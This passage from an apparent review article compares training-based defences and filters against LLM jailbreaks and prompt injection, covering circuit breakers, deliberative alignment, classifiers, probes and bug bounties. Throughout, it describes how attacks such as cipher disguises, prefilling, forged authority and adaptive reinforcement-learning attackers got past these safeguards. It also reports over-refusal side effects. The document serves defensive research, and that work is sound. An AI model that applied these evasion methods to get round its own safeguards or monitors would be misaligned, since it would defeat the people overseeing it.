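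R2D2 also scored 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary model. Some of that gap may instead be because R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning.

Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from older research on images. Training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones. Meaningful robustness has come only from training that keeps searching for attacks as the weights change, and only for the kinds of attack it searches over. Large developers now have strong attacking models to do this searching. OpenAI appears to have used such models to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, which is a looser version of the same idea. How well this works depends on whether the attacking models find the attacks that outsiders will find.

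### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tried to avoid listing attacks, since attackers can word a request in endless ways. They reasoned that the harmful answer must pass through similar internal states whatever the prompt. Their method, circuit breaking, changes the model's weights so that those states no longer lead to a coherent answer.

It needs two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, mostly with the requests removed so that the model's existing refusals don't get in the way. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a modified copy to minimise

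L = c₁ × max(0, cos(r(h), r′(h))) + c₂ × ‖r(b) − r′(b)‖

where h is a harmful text, b is a harmless one, and r and r′ are the activations of the original and modified models on that text. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the modified model's activations on harmful text away from the original ones, and the max stops the push once they are unrelated. The second term penalises any change on harmless text. At step t of T, c₁ is α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ is αt/2T for some constant α, so training begins entirely on disruption and ends with equal weight on both terms.

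On HarmBench, the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 77% to 10% for Mistral and from 38% to 4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training used none of these attacks. Supplying the start of Llama's reply worked 3% of the time, down from 85%. Versions of the method also cut harmful answers to manipulated images and harmful actions by a model using tools by more than 80% each.

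General ability hardly changed, with Llama's conversation score going from 8.05 to 8.00. But the models refused harmless requests more often. The refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Llama's four extra refusals per hundred harmless requests would be a serious problem for a public service, and a test of ability alone would not have detected them. Resistance also depended on which kinds of harm the training texts covered. Training on cybercrime alone protected less well against other harms than training on a broad category of illegal activities did.

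Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) overcame the reported resistance by improving the strongest attack in the original paper. This attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model instead of the prompt's words. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 16% on Mistral and 10% on Llama. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* reports that a better search procedure and starting point raised these rates to 57% and 52%. Schwinn and Geisler then sampled 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer succeeded, which brought both rates to 100%.

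That attack requires the weights, so it is weak evidence about a model behind an interface, and part of the increase came from counting more attempts. Nasr and colleagues' result is more damaging because their attack used only text. They used reinforcement learning, with feedback from the target, to train an attacking model that succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. An attacker who searches can evidently find prompts that produce a harmful answer without the usual harmful states, even though those states may well be similar across most prompts, as Zou and colleagues assumed.

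### Reasoning over a written policy

In ordinary refusal training, the model never sees the rules and has to infer them from thousands of examples. It then has to decide immediately how to begin its reply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a four-step method meant to fix both problems. The company used this method for o1 and its other early reasoning models.

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
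2. Give that model harmful and borderline prompts together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering. A second model that has the policy filters the results. Then delete the policy from the prompts and keep the reasoning and answers.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples. Because the policy is no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn its content as well as how to apply it.
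4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with scores from a model that can consult the policy.

People don't have to write or label any answers, so a developer can produce new training data quickly after changing the policy, but still has to retrain the model.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 a request in a simple cipher and tells it not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the text in its chain of thought, recognises a request for help evading the police, recalls the policy and refuses. Such disguises worked in 2023 because safety training had not covered them. A model that first works out what a request means can apply the same rule whatever the request's form, which directly addresses mismatched generalisation.

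OpenAI reported that o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Improving on both at once is unusual, and a stricter threshold can't do it, so the model must have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the policy training, because o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o.

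Longer reasoning seems to help a little. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that o1 did somewhat better with more computation, but on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation. He also points out that the test jailbreaks were designed for models without this training, and that attackers would develop new ones aimed at the reasoning itself. More reasoning should help most when a model has failed to notice what a prompt means.

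A follow-up, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models. This fits Wolf and colleagues' account, in which training makes bad behaviour rare without removing the part of the model that produces it.

### Inferring the user's intent

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) applies a narrower version of the idea to small models. Its method, Intent-FT, trains a model to write down what the user is trying to achieve before it answers.

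The researchers started with 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request behind it. A larger teacher model received both versions and wrote short reasoning that led from the disguised prompt to the real request, followed by a safe reply. The model in training received only the disguised prompt and learned to produce the reasoning and the reply. The researchers added 500 harmless prompts with the same kind of reasoning so that the model would infer an intention every time. They left out any label of "safe" or "harmful" because a wrong label could cause a needless refusal. In use, a special marker after each prompt makes the trained model begin its response with the inferred intention.

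The tests used 100 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10. The table shows success rates before and after training.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the whole request | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| Fixed fictional template | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
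| Template with an ending found by search | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | not possible |

These are large reductions from only 600 examples, and 60 jailbreak prompts did nearly as well as 100. The rewriting attack also had up to 45 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed.

Two experiments by Yeo and colleagues suggest that the stated intention itself helps models resist jailbreaks, beyond the effect of extra safety training. In the first, they trained the models on plain harmful requests with refusals. This did nothing against the rewriting attack, which succeeded on Llama 98% of the time afterwards, but the comparison is not quite fair because the training set contained no jailbreak prompts. The second experiment provides better evidence. They gave untrained models the intentions written by trained ones,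 along with jailbreaks that had already worked. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted almost all of these jailbreaks, and Llama resisted many. Qwen benefited much less, so a correct reading of the user's intent helps only a model that is already inclined to refuse.

The side effects varied by model. Llama's score fell by 4.8 percentage points on a test of science questions, 2.2 on school mathematics and 1.6 on graduate-level science. Qwen's score didn't fall on any of the three tests and rose on two. On 250 harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a student asking how to "smash" an exam, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused less often than before. Every answer also becomes longer because the model writes out an intention first.

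Yeo and colleagues adapted the search attack to the new form of reply, and the rewriting attack revises its prompts based on what the model writes. But they didn't build an attack specifically to make the model infer an innocent intention, which is an attacker's obvious next step. The 49% on Qwen suggests that such an attack could work.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) takes this approach further. It trains a model to write an assessment and then an explicit decision before replying, and accepts that safety training will mainly affect a few early tokens. The trained and untrained models differ most around the decision and then gradually converge. The trained model no longer has the weakness of relying on a stock refusal phrase, because its early tokens now contain a judgement about the request. But if an attacker can induce the wrong decision, the rest of the answer has little protection of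 its own, which is the problem Qi and colleagues set out to solve.

### Ranking instructions by source

A model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, whether the text came from the developer, the business running the service, the user or a web page. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, in an order OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules come first, then the system prompt, then the user, and then any material the model reads during a task.

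To teach a model to rank instructions by their source, a developer marks each part of the sequence with its source and builds examples in which a lower-ranked part contradicts a higher-ranked one. The model learns to reply as though the contradicting instruction were not there. The training also needs examples in which a lower-ranked instruction is legitimate, or the model will learn to ignore instructions that its user wanted it to follow.

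This training suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. Text on a web page has no authority to give orders, so the model can ignore any instructions it contains without judging whether they are harmful. Users are allowed to make requests, and the ranking only places the developer's rules above those requests. The model must still judge whether a request breaks the rules, and jailbreaks target that judgment.

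Even against prompt injection, trained defences have failed to stop stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two defences that train a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore instructions in the accompanying data. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a test in which models carry out office tasks with tools, but an automated search that revised its attacks against the defence succeeded 96% of the time. Against StruQ, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case.

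Most of the successful attacks imitated the style of higher-ranked text. The model has learned to recognise authority partly from writing style, which an attacker controls. A service can remove forged source markers from a web page before the model reads it, but it can't remove every sentence that sounds as if it came from the operator.

### Limits of the experiments

Apart from OpenAI's work on o1, nearly all these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. It is unclear whether larger models would resist attacks better or worse. In Yeo and colleagues' tests without any added defence, GPT-4.1 mini resisted the endings found by search better than the two smaller models did, probably because strings of nonsense confused it less. But the fictional template succeeded against it 86% of the time, compared with 49% and 63% for the smaller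 models. More capable models may be harder to confuse with nonsense but also easier to persuade. OpenAI's scores for Astra show that trained refusals on a large model can become much stronger from one release to the next, though the company changed much else at the same time.

The success rates can't be compared across papers. Wei and colleagues counted any reply on the forbidden topic as a success, regardless of its quality, while Yeo and colleagues required the maximum score from a judge. Judges also make mistakes. When Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers that their judge had labeled harmless, three were harmful.

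Most of the original evaluations used attacks that existed before the defence, and the tests by Nasr and colleagues show how misleading this can be. But Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large amount of computation and tested only whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a day's computing on ordinary hardware can break it. That is the right standard for a defence used alone. In a deployed service, though, repeated attempts can get an account banned, a risk the attackers in these experiments didn't face, so training that only slows attacks could help a good deal there. Nasr and colleagues also broke filters by similar means, so their results do not favour filters over training.

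Side effects are the hardest thing to test. Researchers check only a handful of abilities and a few hundred harmless requests, and the same method can affect two similar models very differently. One training defence that Yeo and colleagues used for comparison lowered Llama's score on school mathematics by 16.3 percentage points but did not lower Qwen's, so testing Qwen alone would not have revealed the loss.

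## Experiments that put filters around the model

A filter can't lower a model's score on school mathematics, so its side effects are easier to count than those of training. It is hard to keep false positives and computation low while stopping attackers who know about the filter.

The earliest filters were moderation tools, which score text against a short list of categories such as violence or self-harm. Guard models do the same job with a fine-tuned language model. Llama Guard established this approach in 2023, classifying prompts and answers against a list of risks. Later guard models covered more languages and more kinds of attack, and one version of Qwen3Guard can check an answer while the model is still generating it.

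*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, points out that earlier open guards have only about 9 to 14 broad categories. The same alarming words appear in attacks, defensive security work and history lessons, so a guard that learns the words instead of the intent will block all three. HaloGuard's training data therefore pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic, in similar words. Across seven standard tests, its smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, a better overall score than guards more than 30 times its size. Blocking 4.3% of harmless traffic would be too much for a public chatbot, though these tests contain far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. All seven tests also use fixed prompts, so they don't measure how well the guard handles attackers who adapt to it.

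HaloGuard takes its method from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people have spent thousands of hours trying to break.

### Written rules and synthetic data

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out which content is harmful and which is harmless. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes common medicines and school chemistry. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, because the classifier has one narrow task and the model's own refusals can deal with the rest.

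The researchers turn the rules into classifiers in four steps.

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes prompts that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in many forms.
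3. For the first prototype, a model also invented new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. The researchers dropped this step from a later version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the harmful ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune language models on all of this, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

Developers don't have to collect or label real attacks, so they can respond to a new threat or a complaint about false positives by editing the rules and generating new data. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier on data generated from a revised constitution.

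Including data from the list of harmless content improved security as well as convenience, raising the classifiers' resistance to attacks by more than 40%. This makes sense because the researchers chose each threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons work needs a more lenient threshold to stay within that limit, which lets more attacks through.

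### Stopping an answer midway

The first generation used an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier read the whole prompt and looked for harmful requests. It also blocked any attempt to set up a secret code with the model, regardless of what the code hid, because the output classifier might not be able to read an answer in that code.

The output classifier reads only the answer. Users expect text to appear as the model writes it, so this classifier can't wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The training loss is

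L = λ × L_text + Σ over t of BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log(p_t) for harmful answers and −log(1 − p_t) for harmless ones, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from losing its general grasp of language, and λ sets how much it counts.

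The service can't undo a decision to stop an answer, so in use the highest estimate so far determines whether it stops. Training directly on the highest estimate is unstable, however, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin by training on the estimate at each token and gradually shift to the highest so far.

A classifier may detect a harmful answer only after the user has received harmful text. The researchers cut each blocked answer at the point where the service would have stopped it, then checked whether the part the user would have received was harmful. It was in 1.17% of about 10,000 attack attempts.

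### Tests of the first generation

Anthropic first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single jailbreak had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

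None of their 113 reports met that standard. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at half the detail, but no report contained answers to more than five at full detail. Many of the better reports relied on weaknesses in the grading. Some used questions reworded until they were nearly innocent, and others contained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms.

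Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial success may not be enough for an attacker. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that a person completes a step 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best red-teamer's results, they assume that the attacker gets full help on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

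0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If one failed step ended the whole project, the classifiers would reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps from 0.95^50, or about 8%, to 0.77^50, or about two in a million. But real attackers can ask again and learn from mistakes, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different layers of defence switched on. The attack success rate was about 16% with no defence, 14% with Claude's trained refusals, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate with no defence was low, probably because many prompts had changed the questions so much that even answers from a model that complied didn't count as successes.

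The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a product anyone could sell. The bug bounty therefore showed only that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers for a long time.

A later version, trained for chemical weapons alone, was far more usable. Anthropic's announcement of the method, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which could be chance. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

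Chemists are refused more often than the average user. On conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of very hard chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% of easier exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, so the mistakes seem to come partly from the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. Broader rules also lead to more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

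For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on this. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's standard, meaning one that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, and another had a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

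The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a would-be weapon-maker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated the accounts and patched the weakness. Even so, skilled people needed less than a week to break the filter completely.

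### Reading the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the remaining failures to judging prompts and answers separately. One class of attack scatters a harmful request among harmless material, and the request becomes visible only when the model reassembles it. In another, the model writes its answer in terms that look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Each classifier lacks information it needs, because the input classifier examines only the prompt and the output classifier only the answer.

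The researchers' solution is an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer. It checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes, repeatedly checks the answer so far in light of the prompt. They didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

Researchers compared the exchange classifier with the older design by rebuilding the older one and putting both through bug bounties with eight questions. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. One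 attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours.

The rate at which vulnerabilities were found fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and would have produced two or fewer by chance roughly a fifth of the time. The statistical evidence for an improvement is weaker than the reason for expecting one. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation because a larger model now had to read the answers.

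### Two stages instead of one

A cascade, such as OpenAI's staged classifiers for Astra, reduces overhead by running a compute-intensive classifier only on exchanges that a small one flags. False positives in the first stage use extra computation but don't inconvenience users. The developer can therefore set that stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack, even though it will then also flag many harmless exchanges.

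In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to the large one. For every 100 units of compute that the large classifier would have used on all traffic, the small one used about 33 and the large one 10, so the small one accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute.

The complete system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate, so the system seems to have lost little security by using less computation.

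No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the cascade, meaning one that got it to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty therefore measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

### How an activation probe works

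Since the first stage was most of the remaining cost, the researchers replaced it with an activation probe. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of trained weights and add up the results. In its simplest form, the probe's estimate at token t is

p_t = σ(z_t), where z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at that token from all the model's layers. W is an equally long list of weights, W·ψ_t is the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

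Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, or more than 20,000 times as many.

A probe this simple makes many errors if researchers train it in the obvious way. One difficulty is that a single odd token can produce a high score and stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore average the scores over the last M tokens:

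z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Averaging over M = 16 tokens worked best. With less averaging, stray tokens caused false alarms, while too much averaging hurt performance, presumably because it diluted short harmful passages. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which takes less memory.

The other difficulty comes from the training labels, which apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them turns harmful later. The paragraph carries the label "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on text that is perfectly innocent. To avoid this, the researchers weight the loss at each token:

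L = Σ over t of w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ over s of exp(z̄_s/τ)

The index s runs over the same tokens as t, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. If the averaged scores at three points are −3, −3 and 3, the last point receives 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In a harmless exchange, any confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight and a heavy penalty. This suits the service, where one false alarm is enough to stop the answer.

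The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one. Both the averaging and the weighting helped, and they worked best together. Reading every layer also worked better than reading only some. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, which is one reason not to use it alone to refuse requests.

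Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the text classifiers' scores than the text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the errors overlapped less. Defence in depth relies on layers failing independently, and this result is some evidence that they can, though the test used only recorded attacks that weren't designed to beat the combination.

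### The production system and the older ones

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on these exchanges depends on a weighted average of the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the three earlier systems. The table shows the computation used by the classifiers alone, as a percentage of the older design's.

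| System | Model it guarded | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150% | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

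The fall in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the production system would need roughly 1% of the computation used to run the model, if applied to Opus 4 traffic. A developer therefore has little financial reason to run a model without filters.

The evidence on security is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. None of them got all eight questions answered at half the detail. If the system were no more secure than the cascade, they would have been expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is very weak evidence that it is more secure. Even at the older design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the production system is at least roughly as secure as the cascade and uses far less compute.

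Anthropic also changed the bounties for the cascade and the production system by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants sample questions with grading guides. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than they look in the table. The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, but a newer model's own refusals could account for some of the improvement.

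How much refusals fell depends heavily on which figure is used for the older design. The paper quotes 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their classifiers in early 2025. The 0.073% in the table comes from a rebuilt version of the older design, with a newly chosen threshold, in its first week on live traffic. The 87% fall that Anthropic reports is from 0.38% to the production system's 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version, the fall is about 32%. The production system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade, but one refusal in 2,000 exchanges is still very few for a public service.

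All four systems covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most people never ask about these subjects, so a filter can be strict about them without affecting many users. Filtering for cyber attacks is much harder, because programmers and security staff routinely make similar requests.

### Probes for cyber attacks

Google DeepMind has tested probes on that harder problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

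Long prompts were the main problem. People give Gemini whole codebases, sometimes close to a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up one sentence. A probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. One version that used the highest score at any token missed none of these attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because with so many tokens, a harmless one is likely to score high.

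The researchers' preferred probe averages its scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average, much as Anthropic's does. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked about equally well but cost 22 times as much. The cascade result also held up. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

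Disguised attacks were much harder to catch. The preferred probe missed 2.4% of requests in well-known jailbreak templates, and Flash missed 8.7%. But when another model rewrote each request as a natural-looking story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

This weakens Anthropic's argument that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The argument may hold on average, but the attack on circuit breakers by Nasr and colleagues was already evidence against it. Anthropic's better results may be partly due to the subject, since weapons chemistry is easier to distinguish from ordinary conversation than malicious code is from other code. Kramár and colleagues also examined only prompts, while Anthropic's probe reads the answer as well, where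 the harm may be more obvious.

### Better models, better probes

The capability gap between a text classifier and the model it guards widens as the model improves, unless the developer enlarges the classifier as well. Probes may have the opposite tendency. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They measured each probe's error as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmless example above a harmful one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. With plenty of training labels, the error followed the rule

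E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the model's size in billions of weights and A and α depend on the task and the family of models. For judging whether statements are true, with one family and Anthropic's type of probe, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size then cuts the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

The rule also held for five other tasks, including recognising harmful requests in jailbreaks and in text that an agent reads. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. On the truth task, the probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while the probe on the largest needed about 240. This reduces the labelling needed to fit a probe to each new model.

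Larger models apparently represent meaning in a form that is easier for a simple probe to read, which the theorems could not guarantee. In Wu and Wei's experiments, probes on larger models recognised harm better, but the experiments used fixed examples and models without safety training. It remains to be tested whether these probes are also harder to evade.

### What evading a filter costs the attacker

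Filters could reduce harm even when an attacker gets past them. If the attacker has to disguise a request, the model must process the disguise as well as the request, and its answer may be worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. In their tests, one attack that rewrites the request lowered a model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, while another attack did not lower it. A jailbreak's success rate did not reliably predict how much ability the model lost.

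Cunningham and colleagues measured how much ability the model lost under two attacks that had defeated the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the hardest GPQA questions when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack left the model with little of its scientific ability. The gap between the two attacks was worrying because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's ability less.

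In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this much more widely, with 28 jailbreaks, five sets of biology and science questions and five Claude models. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost only 7.7%. On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

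Much of the difference comes from how well models decode the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used some kind of cipher, and weaker models often failed to work out what the question was. Stronger models decoded it and had enough ability left to answer it. Ciphers once limited misuse by ruining the reply, but this protection weakens with each new model.

The losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on the hardest GPQA questions and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology. In a preliminary experiment in which Opus 4.6 worked on a longer task by itself, the average loss across several jailbreaks was 40%.

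Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and some that often do lower the model's score by about a third, which leaves attackers with a weaker model. But the strongest attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifiers and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. That test counted only the classifiers' verdicts, not account reviews or bans.

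Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They still advise developers who are arguing that a release is safe not to assume that a jailbroken model will be much less capable. A developer who wants to rely on a loss of capability should first measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

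## Experiments that compare and combine the two

A fair comparison of training and filters would start from one base model. Researchers would train several versions of it to resist jailbreaks, put the same filters around each version, and attack every combination. Three large studies have tested many attacks and defences under a single protocol, but they added defences to models that developers had already trained to refuse, and did not retrain any. They can therefore show the effect of training only by comparing models that also differ in size, age and whatever filters their providers run.

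Luo and Han explain this choice on practical grounds, since retraining needs the weights and a lot of computing power. Smaller studies have made the same choice. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models but only defences that need no retraining. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, leaves out both safety fine-tuning and output classifiers because they would make it harder to tell why a defence had failed.

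The closest thing to a direct comparison is still Sharma and colleagues' replay of red-teamers' prompts, in which the classifiers stopped far more attacks than Claude's trained refusals did. Skilled people had written those prompts to attack a model already trained to refuse, so the replay probably understates how well refusals work against ordinary users.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that trained refusals miss 10 attacks in 100 and a filter misses 5 in 100. The share that gets past both is

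P(both miss) = P(refusal misses) × P(filter misses, given that the refusal missed)

Suppose that the model's refusals alone miss 10 in 100 attacks and the filter alone misses 5 in 100. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 5% of the 10 attacks that get past the refusals, so 0.5 in 100 get past both. If the filter misses half of those 10, 5 in 100 get past both. The refusals then add nothing to the filter, because every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the refusals. If the two defences miss entirely different attacks, none get through.

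Testing each defence separately can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters when an attacker can retry. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once if 0.5% of attempts get through, and about a 40% chance if 5% do.

False positives also add up. If two layers each stop 2% of harmless requests, together they stop between 2% and 4%. Layers that catch different attacks may well stop different harmless requests, which would put the total near 4%.

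### Which filters fail together

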